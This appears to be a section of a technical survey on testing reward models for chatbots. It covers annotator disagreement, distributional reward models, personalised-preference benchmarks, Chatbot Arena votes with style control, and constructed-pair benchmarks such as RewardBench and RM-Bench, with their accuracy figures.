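The researchers measured this with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. A detector gives each pair a score that predicts how divided people will be. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen pair on which people were strongly divided gets a higher score than a randomly chosen pair on which they agreed. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1.

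A small margin between an ordinary reward model's scores for two answers doesn't identify prompts that will divide users. With small margins as the detector, all the models that give each answer a single score did slightly worse than chance, with AUROCs from 0.400 to 0.494 (chance is 0.5).

The alternative is a distributional reward model, which predicts a range of opinions about each answer. In one version, the model gives an answer a mean reward μ and a spread σ. The difference between two rewards then follows a normal curve with

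mean = μ_A − μ_B

variance = σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B

where ρ is the correlation between people's opinions of the two answers. (If the answers are nearly identical, someone who likes one will like the other.) A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 as a slight preference and anything larger as a significant preference. Training adjusts the means and spreads until the predicted shares match the annotators' actual labels.

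For example, let A's mean be 0.2 higher than B's, and let ρ be 0. The predicted labels depend heavily on the spreads:

| Label | Both spreads 0.2 | Both spreads 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| A significantly better | under 1% | 18% |
| A slightly better | 14% | 24% |
| Tie | 85% | 27% |
| B slightly better | under 1% | 20% |
| B significantly better | under 1% | 11% |

A reward model with one score per answer would give the same margin of 0.2 for two answers that nearly everyone finds equally good as for two that divide people. The distributional model can distinguish these cases.

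The best distributional model on HelpSteer2 predicts how many annotators would give each rating from 1 to 5. Its AUROC was 0.648, compared with 0.489 for the best single-score model. On MultiPref, the version with means and spreads reached 0.615. These results are modest, because even at an AUROC of 0.648 the detector gets the order wrong about 35% of the time. Pairwise accuracy barely changed. On HelpSteer2, the version with means and spreads scored 68.4% and the best ordinary model 68.3%, so a test that reports only accuracy would not show the improvement.

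LLM judges also tend to pick a winner when annotators disagree. In MultiPref, a judge picked a winner in 73.8% of the pairs that annotators disagreed on and 73.1% of the pairs they agreed on. When annotators were divided over whether a chatbot should comply or refuse, the judge favoured the answer that complied 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time. If a company decided that its chatbot should refuse whenever a substantial minority of users would want it to, the judge would mark the chatbot down for that policy, however well it wrote its refusals.

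Zhang and colleagues recommend removing divisive examples from general tests that use LLM judges, which would be fairer to such a chatbot. But removing them also makes a judge look better at predicting people's choices than it is, so a developer who does this should still report results on the removed examples.

### Noise or taste?

Zhang and colleagues think most disagreement between annotators reflects differences in taste, which a single score can't represent. The usual practice of averaging labels or taking a majority vote treats disagreement as noise, on the assumption that some annotators failed to identify the better answer.

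Suppose 60 out of 100 people choose a short answer and 40 choose a long one. A reward model that favours short answers has 60% accuracy on these labels, whatever the reason for the disagreement. It may be that everyone would prefer the short answer if they read carefully, but each person makes a mistake 40% of the time. More labels would then reveal the better answer, and a chatbot trained to write short answers would suit everyone. Or it may be that 60 people always prefer short answers and 40 always prefer long ones. More labels would not remove that disagreement, and the same chatbot would disappoint 40% of its users.

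Asking the same people about a second, similar pair can show whether a 60/40 split comes from noise or from differences in taste. If it is pure noise, a person will make the same kind of choice both times 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), whereas if it is pure taste, they will do so every time. Collecting one label from each of many people doesn't measure how consistent each person is.

There is decent evidence of noise in the summary data. Taking the most common choice among three annotators raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. Researchers agreed with one another about 95% of the time when they discussed comparisons, and 65% to 80% of the time when they didn't. Discussion can reveal overlooked mistakes, but it can also lead people to give in to a confident colleague. The researchers had also agreed on what a good summary was, which left less room for differences in taste.

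The high rate of disagreement in MultiPref doesn't show that annotators' tastes differ either. If four annotators with the same taste each made an independent mistake on 10% of pairs, at least one would disagree with the others on 34% of pairs. That is close to MultiPref's 39%, though its definition of a diverging pair excludes some mild disagreements.

The list of causes is better evidence that annotators disagree because of taste, since length, format and unclear prompts account for much more of the disagreement than errors do. But Zhang and colleagues inferred these causes by reading the answers, so they couldn't distinguish a tired annotator who picked the longer answer without finishing it from one who wanted more detail. The three researchers also agreed only moderately on the causes, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58.

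Annotator errors and differences in taste probably each explain the disagreement on some prompts. Errors should be more common where the instructions define a good answer and checking it takes effort, as with code. Differences in taste should be more common where the prompt leaves the length, format or purpose open. A developer could find out which matters more for a particular product by having a few dozen annotators each judge many similar pairs of responses, then judge some of the same pairs again a few weeks later.

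### Tests based on individual preferences

If taste matters, a good reward model should favour different answers for different people. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 2,830 questions, each from a different user, about the arts, lifestyle and society. An existing dataset supplied each user's past questions and a list of what the user wanted the answer to cover. Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer meant to cover the items on this list and another meant to avoid them. A reward model is right if it scores the first answer higher.

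In the main test, the reward models received the question and the answers but no information about the user. Gemini 3 Flash was the most accurate, scoring 72.4% on the arts, 75.9% on lifestyle and 75.5% on society. When Gemini also received the user's list, it scored between 97.8% and 99.1%. Ma and colleagues interpret the gap of more than 20 points as room for reward models to learn personal preferences.

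Unsurprisingly, a model without information about the user misses personal preferences. It is more puzzling that accuracy was so far above 50%. Ma and colleagues explain that many of the users' wishes overlap with general good advice. In one example, a user asking about a problem at work wanted the answer to cover communication with a supervisor. Most people would probably prefer that answer to one that covered only technical details.

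The rejected answers were also somewhat worse in general, with human raters scoring their helpfulness between 4.30 and 4.55 out of 5, compared with 4.89 to 4.97 for the chosen answers. Simple classifiers that used only stylistic features, such as sentence length or the frequency of common words, picked the chosen answer 61% to 65% of the time. Ma and colleagues consider this low enough to rule out a stylistic shortcut, but some of the reward models did no better. The near-perfect scores with the list are also less impressive than they look, because Gemini had written the answers from that same list.

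Adding a user's past questions directly to the reward model's input made it less accurate. The researchers then trained a separate model to predict the user's wishes from these questions, and gave the reward model the predictions instead. This recovered the lost accuracy and often made the reward model more accurate than it was without the user's history. So past behaviour does contain information about taste, but an ordinary reward model can't easily use it.

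In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) put the preference into the prompt. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four answers that differed in formality, length, technical level, objectivity and structure. A language model then wrote a separate prompt to suit each answer, so the same answer is right for one prompt and wrong for another. For example, one prompt asked for a precise legal definition of armed robbery, to suit a short and very formal answer, and another asked for an explanation to teenagers at a safety workshop, to suit a long, casual one.

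Among 24 reward models and judging methods, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B had the best pairwise accuracy, at 70.0%. It reached about 73% on chat and safety prompts, but only 67.7% on writing and 65.9% on reasoning. Picking the right answer out of four was harder, and the best accuracy any method achieved was 49.3%, compared with 25% for guessing.

Zhou and Li also reworded each prompt twice without changing the preference. Skywork ranked the four answers in the same order for all three wordings 58% of the time. Qwen3-235B, a much larger general model, ranked all four answers at once. It had almost the same pairwise accuracy as Skywork (69.8%) but gave the same ranking for all three wordings only 16% of the time.

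These failures have a different cause from those of a reward model that has no information about the user. An ordinary reward model takes both the prompt and the answer as input, so it can give the casual definition a high score for the workshop and a low score for the lawyer. One score per answer is enough when the prompt states the preference, and better training could in principle fix the errors. Otherwise, the reward model needs other information about the person.

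Zhou and Li note that language models wrote both the prompts and the answers in their test, and that reward models might rank differently on text written by people. The people whose preferences were at issue did not choose between the answers in either test. In a stronger test, users would compare answers to their own questions, and researchers would then check whether a reward model predicts each user's choices better when given that user's earlier ones.

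## Tests on blind votes from the public, by prompt type

On Chatbot Arena, a public voting site, visitors enter a prompt and compare answers from two chatbots. They can pick one or call a tie, and the site reveals the chatbots' names only after they vote. Voters know what they wanted from their own prompts, whereas OpenAI's contractors had to guess what customers wanted when they ranked answers to customers' prompts. But nobody trains the voters or checks their work, and each pair of answers gets only one vote.

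### From votes to a test

In October 2024, Frick and colleagues built a test for reward models, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), from these votes. They chose 20 popular, high-ranking chatbots and sampled 50,000 contests so that each chatbot appeared about equally often. After deleting duplicates, personal information and potentially harmful conversations, they kept 16,038 of the remaining contests.

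They report 6,120 voters. This may be a mistake, because they give the same number for their training experiment, where it fits the 12,190 votes and the reported average of 1.99 votes per person.

The test leaves out ties. The researchers don't report how many votes remain, but readers can calculate the number for individual languages from the accuracy scores. The set has 568 German prompts, and every reward model's accuracy on them is a multiple of 1/350 (the highest, 67.71%, is 237/350), so 350 of the 568 votes must have been decisive. The same arithmetic gives 218 of 338 for Korean and 217 of 321 for Japanese, or 64% across the three languages. If the share is similar in other languages, the test has roughly 10,000 decisive pairs, and its overall accuracies have a margin of error of about ±1 percentage point.

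### Results in 2024

The best reward model, Athene-RM-70B, agreed with 66.6% of the decisive votes, and an ensemble of LLM judges agreed with 68.6%. Even a rule that always picks the longer answer agreed with 59.8% and beat five of the 13 reward models.

Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B came last with 56.6%, despite scoring 93.8% on RewardBench. Yet its ranking of the 20 chatbots had a Spearman correlation of 0.95 with the human ranking, slightly higher than Athene's 0.93. The longer-answer rule was more accurate than Skywork on single votes, but its ranking had a correlation of only 0.34 because its mistakes always help the chatbots that write the most. In *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, a summary on the platform's blog, Frick, Li and colleagues suggest that accuracy may be the better guide for tasks that rank single answers, such as training, and Spearman correlation for tasks that rank chatbots.

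The table shows accuracy by prompt type, in per cent. A prompt can belong to several types.

| Prompt type | Judge ensemble | Athene-RM-70B | Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Always pick the longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 68.6 | 66.6 | 56.6 | 59.8 |
| Hard | 69.5 | 66.4 | 56.2 | 59.7 |
| Easy | 69.6 | 66.9 | 56.7 | 59.2 |
| Instruction following | 69.8 | 66.5 | 56.4 | 57.1 |
| Code | 68.0 | 66.9 | 56.4 | 61.4 |
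| Mathematics | 73.6 | 68.6 | 55.8 | 57.5 |
| Similar responses | 68.2 | 65.8 | 55.9 | 61.3 |

Prompt type makes little difference. Athene's scores all lie within 3 points of one another, and its small advantage on mathematics is within the margin of error (about ±2 points for that category). The judge ensemble is clearly better on mathematics than on anything else, but this depends on the judges' instructions. GPT-4o scored 72.6% on mathematics with instructions from the Arena-Hard benchmark and 68.2% with those from the AlpacaEval benchmark. Its scores over all prompts were almost the same (67.7% and 67.1%).

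A reward model that scores similarly on every type of prompt may not be equally good at all of them, since the human ceiling may differ by type. None of the categories covers creative writing.

Athene also loses less than a point on pairs with similar responses, which is odd because these ought to be harder to tell apart. Perhaps voters call a tie on the closest pairs, and the test drops those. This is hard to check because the researchers don't say how similar the responses had to be.

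Athene was slightly more accurate on non-English prompts (67.9%) than on English ones (65.5%). Results for single languages are much less reliable. The highest accuracy in any category is 81.4%, for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro judging answers to Italian prompts. It judged 70 of 86 pairs correctly, so the margin of error is ±8 points. Luck probably also played a part, because this is the highest of more than 500 accuracy figures.

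### When the shorter answer wins

Another category contains pairs in which the shorter answer won the vote. On these, the accuracy of the longer-answer rule falls from 59.8% to 6.1%. (It would be 0% if the rule and the category used the same measure of length, so their measures probably differ slightly.) Most of the 28 reward models and judges that Frick and colleagues tested also did badly. Eleven scored below 50%, and another 12 between 50% and 56%.

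This category contains only pairs where the voter chose the shorter answer, and selecting pairs by vote would lower the score of even a perfect reward model. Low scores here therefore don't show that nearly all of the models are badly biased towards long answers. Suppose that in 700 of 1,000 pairs, 75% of people prefer the longer answer, and in the other 300, 75% prefer the shorter one. With one vote per pair, the shorter answer wins about 175 of the first group and 225 of the second, or 400 in all. A model that always picks the more popular answer matches 75% of all votes, but only 56% of the votes in those 400 pairs, because in 175 of them the voter disagreed with the majority.

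The selection can also give a bad model a high score. A rule that always picks the shorter answer would score about 94% on this category but about 40% on the whole test.

A more useful figure is how often a model picks the longer answer across all pairs. One can estimate this by assuming the shorter answer won 40% of the votes, which fits the 59.8% for the longer-answer rule. The last two columns below depend on that assumption.

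| Model | Accuracy on all pairs | Accuracy when the shorter answer won | Accuracy when the longer answer won (estimate) | Picks the longer answer (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59% | 63% | 57% | 49% |
| Athene-RM-70B | 67% | 56% | 74% | 62% |
| Judge ensemble | 69% | 55% | 77% | 64% |
| Starling-RM-34B | 63% | 39% | 79% | 72% |

Voters picked the longer answer about 60% of the time, so Athene and the judge ensemble favour longer answers only slightly more often than voters do. Starling favours them much more. This alone doesn't prove that Starling is biased, because the perfect model in the example picks the longer answer in 70% of pairs when individual voters do so in only 60%. But Starling is also less accurate than Athene overall, so it probably gives length too much weight. Nemotron is the most accurate of the 28 on pairs where the shorter answer won, but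 among the least accurate overall. It has no general preference for long answers, which seems to have made it less accurate on these votes.

A longer answer may be more complete, or it may just look as if more work went into it, so voters may not be right to prefer it. Frick and colleagues have some evidence on this for code. They also built pairs from MBPP-Plus, a set of programming problems with automatic tests, in which one chatbot had written both a correct and an incorrect program. The longer-answer rule picked the correct program in only 31% of these pairs, but it picked the voters' favourite in 61% of pairs about code.

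The comparison isn't quite fair, because the problems were different and the researchers had told the chatbots to explain each part of the program in comments. Visitors who ask about code may also want an explanation with their working program. Still, the contrast suggests that voters don't prefer longer answers only because those answers are more often correct.

### Style control

The platform has a method for separating style from the rest of an answer's appeal, called style control. It adds measures of style to the Bradley–Terry formula when computing the chatbots' ratings. If s(X) and s(Y) are the ratings of two chatbots, then

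log-odds that X beats Y = s(X) − s(Y) + β × (style of X's answer − style of Y's answer)

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of winning to the probability of losing. β measures how much style sways voters. Frick and colleagues control for length and Markdown, the formatting code behind headings, lists and bold text.

Suppose X beats Y in 60% of contests, a log-odds of 0.41, and X's answers are usually longer. If the extra length contributes 0.30, the difference in ratings contributes only 0.11, so the formula would predict that X wins 53% of the time when answers are equally long. The value of β can be estimated from the votes because the difference in length varies from prompt to prompt. If X wins more often when its answer is unusually long, the calculation attributes part of its success to length.

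The adjustment can have a modest effect. When Frick and colleagues applied it to votes on chatbots they had trained with different reward models, the best chatbot's lead over the original model fell from 38 rating points to 32.

Style control assumes that length and formatting are separate from quality, which is sometimes wrong. If one chatbot writes longer answers because it covers the exceptions to a tax rule and the other doesn't, the adjustment takes away credit that the first deserves. Style control also can't correct for anything it doesn't measure, such as a confident tone.

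Style control adjusts the chatbots' ratings but leaves the votes unchanged. The accuracies in both tables above come from these unadjusted votes, so a reward model still scores better if it shares the voters' taste in style.

### Scores since 2024

Reward models have become better at predicting these votes. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) saw the quality of the training data as the main problem. They gathered 40 million preference pairs, mostly from public collections, and trained on 26 million of them. Human annotators checked a small part with help from search engines and language models. Language models then labelled more pairs, using similar human-labelled pairs as examples, and the researchers used reward models to decide which of the remaining pairs needed new labels.

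The reward models are ordinary Bradley–Terry models. Versions built from Qwen models with 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters scored 65.3%, 67.6%, 69.5% and 70.6% on the PPE votes. The 1.7-billion-parameter version roughly matched GPT-4o and did slightly better than Athene-RM-70B, which is about 40 times its size.

The figure of 70.6% was still the highest in a comparison that Wang, He and colleagues published in their paper *Diffusion Reward Models* (September 2026). They took the figure from Liu and colleagues rather than running the model again. Their own reward models start from random noise and refine it step by step into a possible reward for an answer. Repeating this many times produces a distribution of rewards, which can have several peaks if people judge the answer differently.

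On the PPE votes, their two models scored 62.5% and 63.0%. The older reward model whose network they reused, FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, scored 63.1%, so the new method didn't improve the score here. It did improve the score on another test, RMB, by about 8 points. The PPE votes aren't a good test of the method's main purpose, because a set with one vote per pair contains no direct information about where people disagree.

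### A second set of votes

Developers who collect training pairs from dozens of public sources may pick up test pairs too. Frick and colleagues acknowledge this problem and reply that they can collect new votes at any time, which would also keep the test up to date with newer chatbots.

The Skywork model's results were less favourable on another set of votes. In *DualEval*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested the 8-billion-parameter version on decisive votes from two other public releases of Arena data. They also tested Arena's own reward model, which has a 32-billion-parameter base and learned from more than five million human preferences. Some of the researchers work at Arena, the company that runs the voting site.

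Li and colleagues report accuracies and sample sizes. The ranges in brackets are the 95% intervals that follow from them.

| Prompt type | Pairs | Skywork (public) | Arena's model (proprietary) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 195 | 57% (50–64) | 74% (67–80) |
| Mathematics | 120 | 71% (62–78) | 88% (80–92) |
| Other expert knowledge | 200 | 66% (59–72) | 72% (65–77) |
| Everyday requests | 376 | 60% (55–64) | 74% (70–78) |

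Over all 891 pairs, Skywork matched the voter about 62% of the time, compared with 70.6% on the PPE votes. Sampling error can't explain the difference. Skywork's training data may have included some of the PPE votes, or the newer pairs may be harder. The mix of prompts may also contribute, since three of the four categories consist of specialised prompts that a language model selected from a collection of expert questions. It can't be the whole explanation, because Skywork scored only 60% on everyday requests.

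Arena's model was 15 to 17 points more accurate than Skywork in three categories, which is far too much to be chance. On other expert knowledge the gap is 6 points, and with 200 pairs that could be luck. (A paired test might settle it, but the study doesn't report the numbers it needs.)

The gap may exist because Arena's model is four times as large. The model may also have learned this crowd's preferences, if many of its five million training pairs came from the same site. Li and colleagues don't specify where those pairs came from, and they concede that relying on a private model makes their work harder to reproduce. The model may not predict choices as well for a developer whose users differ from Arena's visitors.

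Both models were about 14 points more accurate on mathematics than on coding. This gap is larger than either model's margin of error and much wider than any in the 2024 results, where Athene's scores on the two differed by less than 2 points. One explanation is that a voter can often check the answer to a mathematics problem, while two programs may both look plausible to someone who doesn't run them. But that would also have been true in 2024, so the choice of prompts or chatbots probably matters too.

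### What the difference does to rankings

Li and colleagues used a reward model to compare 18 recent chatbots without collecting new votes. Each chatbot answered the same prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and the researchers ranked the chatbots by those scores. The table shows the Spearman correlations between these rankings and Arena's public leaderboards, which are based on votes.

| Prompt type | Skywork | Arena's model |
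|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Mathematics | 0.54 | 0.86 |
| Other expert knowledge | 0.25 | 0.87 |

The difference is largest for other expert knowledge, where the two models' pairwise accuracies are closest, at 66% and 72%. A developer who looked only at those accuracies might have picked the public model because it is free, and ended up with a ranking that barely resembles the voters'.

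On everyday requests, the two reward models' rankings of the 18 chatbots had a correlation of only 0.25. Each ranking came from 76,500 comparisons, based on 500 prompts that all the chatbots had answered, so random errors should mostly have averaged out. At least one of the models must therefore systematically favour some chatbots over others.

As a remedy, Li and colleagues combine the reward scores with results on benchmark questions that have right answers. They assume that each chatbot has a single level of ability, and that each question has a difficulty and a sharpness (how well it separates stronger chatbots from weaker ones). They then use both kinds of data to estimate the same abilities. With this method, the rankings based on the two reward models had correlations of 0.96 for coding, 0.99 for mathematics and 0.84 for other expert knowledge.

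Adding benchmark results makes the ranking more stable, but not necessarily closer to people's preferences. The benchmark results are the same whichever reward model the researchers use, so they make the two rankings more similar. For mathematics, Arena's model had a correlation of 0.86 with the public leaderboard on its own, but only 0.70 when combined with the benchmark results. The chatbots that solve the most competition problems don't always give the answers voters like best.

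### What one vote per pair leaves out

Each pair has only one vote, so we can't calculate how often two voters would agree, and these tests have no measured human ceiling. The reward models' results do provide a lower limit on that ceiling. Skywork's 70.6% suggests that the ceiling for the PPE votes is at least about 70%, and that Athene still had room to improve in 2024, unless luck or leaked test data raised Skywork's score. Arena's model scored 88% on mathematics, and even the low end of the interval puts the ceiling for those pairs at 80% or more.

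It is unknown how much higher the ceilings are. Showing a few hundred of the pairs to several other people might not settle this, because they wouldn't have written the prompts. Someone who asks for "a short summary of this contract" might know that they need the cancellation terms, and choose the answer that includes them. Outsiders would have to guess, so they might agree with one another more or less often than with the original voter. Asking the same visitors to vote again would also be difficult, since the median visitor voted only once in the one set of votes for which Frick and colleagues give details.

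The votes come from many occasional voters, so no single person's taste can dominate the result. Combining votes cancels out individual quirks but not the tastes that most visitors share, and people who seek out a website for comparing chatbots are probably more interested in the technology than most users are. Frick and colleagues therefore overstate the case when they describe the votes as an unbiased estimate of real-world preferences on the grounds that they combine the views of many different people. More than half of the PPE prompts are in English, 11% are in Russian, and 2% are in Japanese, so a company with mostly Japanese customers would have only 217 decisive votes to use.

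## Tests on pairs built to differ in one subtle way

When a voter on a public site picks the longer of two answers, we can't tell whether they liked the extra content or just how it looked. Researchers can separate these two reasons by building the pair themselves. They take a correct answer, change one thing to make it wrong, and check whether a reward model scores the correct version higher.

This design suits errors that people tend to overlook. Crowdworkers in the study by Hosking and colleagues, for example, missed more factual errors when an answer sounded confident. Constructed pairs also avoid the low accuracy ceilings that result when annotators disagree. In *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) put the ceiling on older sets of annotators' choices at 60–70%. They argue that when one answer is verifiably better, a good reward model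 should pick it every time.

These tests give no direct evidence of what people prefer, because the labels come only from checked facts or rules. They also count every error equally, so missing a wrong date in an anecdote lowers a reward model's score as much as missing a wrong dose in medical advice.

### The first RewardBench

Lambert and colleagues built RewardBench from 2,985 pairs covering chat, safety and reasoning. For code, they paired a working program with a buggy version of it. Other pairs differed in many ways at once. One subset paired answers from GPT-4 Turbo with answers from Alpaca 7B, a much weaker model, so a reward model could score well by recognising which answer came from the stronger model.

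The best reward model in the 2024 paper scored 89.0%. By May 2025 the top scores had passed 95%, and Wang, Zeng and colleagues, who made HelpSteer3-Preference, said the test was no longer relevant for the strongest models. They also pointed to shortcuts in the data. In the mathematics pairs, correct solutions put the final result in a box, while wrong ones put it after the heading "# Answer", so a reward model could pick the right solution from the format alone. In some of the harder chat pairs, GPT-4 had decided which answer was better, which favoured reward models trained on GPT-4's preferences.

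Test prompts also leaked into training data. According to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), the developers of the Skywork reward models removed 4,957 pairs from a training set of roughly 80,000 because they overlapped with RewardBench prompts.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues, who developed the Skywork-Reward-V2 models, compared 31 open reward models on RewardBench and seven newer tests. As RewardBench scores rose from about 80% to over 90%, scores on the other tests did not reliably improve. Of the top 20 models on RewardBench, 16 shared a base model or had very similar training data, so the group represented fewer independent successes than it seemed to. Researchers still report RewardBench scores out of habit and to compare their results with older work. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026), for example, describes the test as close to saturation but still uses it.

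### RM-Bench: a wrong word and a better layout

In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) built pairs with smaller differences. For chat prompts, GPT-4o wrote an answer, and the researchers prompted it to insert factual errors. Human annotators checked that the original was correct and the altered version was wrong. The researchers dropped any prompt that failed either check, which left fewer than 200 of the 519 prompts.

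Each math or code pair contains a correct and an incorrect answer, chosen from several GPT-4o answers to the same problem and checked using known solutions and automatic tests. These pairs are less tightly controlled, because two attempts at a problem can differ in more than the mistake. In the safety pairs, one answer refuses a request and the other complies, so the difference isn't subtle.

In one pair, both answers explain Schrödinger's cat. The correct answer says that the cat illustrates quantum superposition, and the wrong answer is identical except that it says "entanglement". The reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B gave the correct answer 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the correct answer therefore has a 50.2% chance of being preferred. When the researchers added a clause about "the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics" to the wrong answer, its score rose to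 4.66, above that of the correct answer.

To test this effect systematically, they made three versions of every answer: a short one, a detailed one in plain text, and a detailed one with Markdown formatting. Comparing each correct version with each wrong version gives nine pairs per prompt:

| | Wrong, short | Wrong, detailed | Wrong, detailed and formatted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, short | Normal | Hard | Hard |
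| Correct, detailed | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| Correct, detailed and formatted | Easy | Easy | Normal |

A pair is Easy if the correct answer looks better, Normal if both answers have the same style, and Hard if the wrong answer looks better. A rule that always picks the more elaborate answer would score 100% on Easy pairs and 0% on Hard ones. A rule that always picks the plainer answer would do the reverse, so a high Hard score shows resistance to style only if the Easy score is high too.

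| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct (tested in 2024) | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 |
| HelpSteer3 model, multilingual data only (2025) | 86.5 | 85.4 | 80.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B (2025) | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M (2025) | 97.6 | 96.9 | 93.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B trained on older Skywork data (2026) | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 |

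The first model in the table had the best average in the 2024 paper. It could often detect errors, choosing the correct response in 74.7% of pairs with matching styles. On Hard pairs, where the wrong response was better presented, its accuracy was 46.6%, slightly worse than guessing. Presentation therefore affected its choices roughly as much as correctness did overall, and more in mathematics and code. Its Hard accuracy was 28.4% in mathematics and 30.7% in code, so it chose the better-presented wrong solution about seven times in ten.

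SOLAR, a chat model that the researchers used as a reward model, has the opposite weakness. It did better when the wrong answer was more elaborate, which suggests a mild preference for short, plain answers.

The control for length isn't perfect. In the chat pairs, the detailed wrong answers are about 16% longer on average than the detailed correct ones, so even a Normal pair can slightly favour the wrong answer if a reward model scores longer answers higher. In the mathematics pairs, the lengths are nearly equal.

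Reward models have since improved much on this test. The best Skywork model scores only about 3 points lower on Hard pairs than on Normal pairs, compared with 28 points lower for the 2024 leader. But a new model can still do poorly on Hard pairs if it is trained on the wrong data. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reports that a new baseline reward model trained on an older Skywork dataset scored 42.4% on them.

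The HelpSteer3 models also show how much the training pairs matter. Wang, Zeng and colleagues started from the same language model and trained one model on their English pairs and another on their multilingual pairs. When both answers were short, the two models were right 84.6% and 84.7% of the time. When the wrong answer was detailed and the correct one stayed short, the English model's accuracy fell to 59.8%, while the multilingual model's fell only to 78.3%.

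### RewardBench 2: one right answer in four

RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts. About 70% are requests that people typed to a chatbot and that the researchers did not find in earlier tests, which makes leaks less likely. In every subset except Ties, the reward model must score the one right answer above three wrong ones, so random guessing gets 25%.

Malik and colleagues used a different method for each subset to decide which answer was right. The last two columns give the accuracy of the leading reward model in their paper, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, and of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro used as a judge.

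| Subset | Prompts | How the researchers fixed the right answer | Skywork | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Two language models had to agree on whether each answer was accurate; the researchers spot-checked | 84.6% | 75.5% |
| Precise instructions | 160 | A program checked the instruction; people checked that following it hadn't spoiled the answer | 66.3% | 61.9% |
| Mathematics | 183 | Majority vote among generated solutions, then a manual check of every prompt | 77.6% | 89.8% |
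| Safety | 450 | GPT-4o applied written rules on when to refuse, then people checked every example | 96.7% | 88.1% |
| Focus | 495 | The wrong answers responded to a slightly altered prompt | 98.4% | 80.5% |

Some of these labels are more reliable than others. A program can verify with certainty that an answer contains no letter u. The factuality labels depend on two language models, and if both make the same factual error, a reward model that also makes it is marked correct. For Focus, the researchers checked the method rather than every example. Each example compares one natural answer with three written to an altered prompt, so a reward model could pick out the wrong answers by something other than relevance.

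With 160 prompts, the margin of error is about ±7 points. Skywork's 32-point gap between Focus and precise instructions is far too large to be chance, but its lead over Gemini on precise instructions is well within the margin. The best model also depends on the task, since Gemini scores 12 points higher than Skywork on mathematics and 18 points lower on Focus. An overall average would hide these differences.

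Skywork's score of 66.3% on precise instructions can't be compared directly with a score from a test with pairs, because Skywork has to rank the right answer above all three wrong ones to succeed. When it fails, it may still rank the right answer above one or two of them, so its pairwise accuracy could be anywhere between 66% and 89%.

Overall scores in later papers are not much higher. Liu, Zeng and colleagues trained an experimental version of the leading model, with 40M in its name, on the same 26 million pairs plus some discarded pairs in which they had swapped the preferred and rejected answers. It averages 86.5% over the six subsets, compared with 84.1% for the leader in the original paper, but scores only 67.8% on precise instructions. *Skill-RM* (2026), which gives a general language model a set of evaluation procedures to follow, reports 85.0% with a 27-billion-parameter model and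 82.9% with a larger one from the same family.

Scores may differ by a point or two between papers because of how they are calculated. Malik and colleagues tried two prompts for each LLM judge and reported the better result. *Open Rubric System* (2026) has a judge compare the right answer with each wrong one in both orders, and counts a win only if the right answer beats them all. *VERA* (2026) has judges pick one of the four answers and averages the score over four arrangements of the list.

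### Where checked answers and human choices part

Suppose 60% of readers overlook a wrong word in a detailed, well-formatted answer and prefer it to a short, correct one. The other 40% notice the word and choose the correct answer. On such pairs, a reward model that always favours the correct answer scores 100% on a constructed test and 40% against individual votes. A model that always favours the well-formatted answer scores 0% on the test and 60% against the votes.

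People can judge code by competing standards. Wang, Zeng and colleagues told their annotators to consider whether a program worked, had enough comments and followed established coding style. A reward model trained only on these annotators' choices scored 94.0% on RM-Bench's Easy pairs and 52.2% on its Hard pairs. The researchers suggest that it did well on Easy pairs and poorly on code because the model gave weight to style. RM-Bench scores code only on correctness, but a software team that has to maintain a program might also want comments.

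Safety labels follow a policy that some users would reject. *VERA* adapted two judges using public data that included Arena votes. Afterwards, accuracy on RewardBench 2's safety subset fell from 81.4% to 50.4% for the 8-billion-parameter judge and from 81.1% to 57.3% for the 14-billion-parameter judge, while scores on the other five subsets rose. The data had no dedicated safety component, so the judges may have learned to prefer answers that comply with requests, or may just have become worse at applying the policy.

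The two kinds of test can also rank reward models differently. In results compiled by Liu, Zeng and colleagues, INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B beats GPT-4o by 76.5% to 64.9% on RewardBench 2. On the public votes collected by Frick and colleagues, GPT-4o leads by 67.7% to 64.2%. In a more extreme case from the first RewardBench paper, the chat model StableLM 2 12B, used as a reward model, scored 89.4% on reasoning pairs but 48.4% on older test sets, which consist mostly of human choices.

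A reward model can still do well on both subtle pairs and public votes. The 40M version of Skywork scores 93.5% on RM-Bench's Hard pairs and 79.8% on the public votes, where the Qwen-based version with 8 billion parameters scores only 70.6%. The developers measured these scores themselves, but unless leaked test data raised the 79.8% score, the human ceiling for those votes is at least about 80%.

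The best case for constructed pairs is a task where a mistake matters and users are unlikely to spot it, such as a drug interaction or a bug that appears only with unusual input. Public votes can reward a convincing mistake, and a developer who trains a chatbot to win those votes may get more of them. Constructed pairs are also better for finding out why a reward model fails. If accuracy drops only when the wrong answer is longer, the developer knows what to fix. (Where a program can check the answer, as with the letter u, the developer can often use the program itself and leave the reward model out.)

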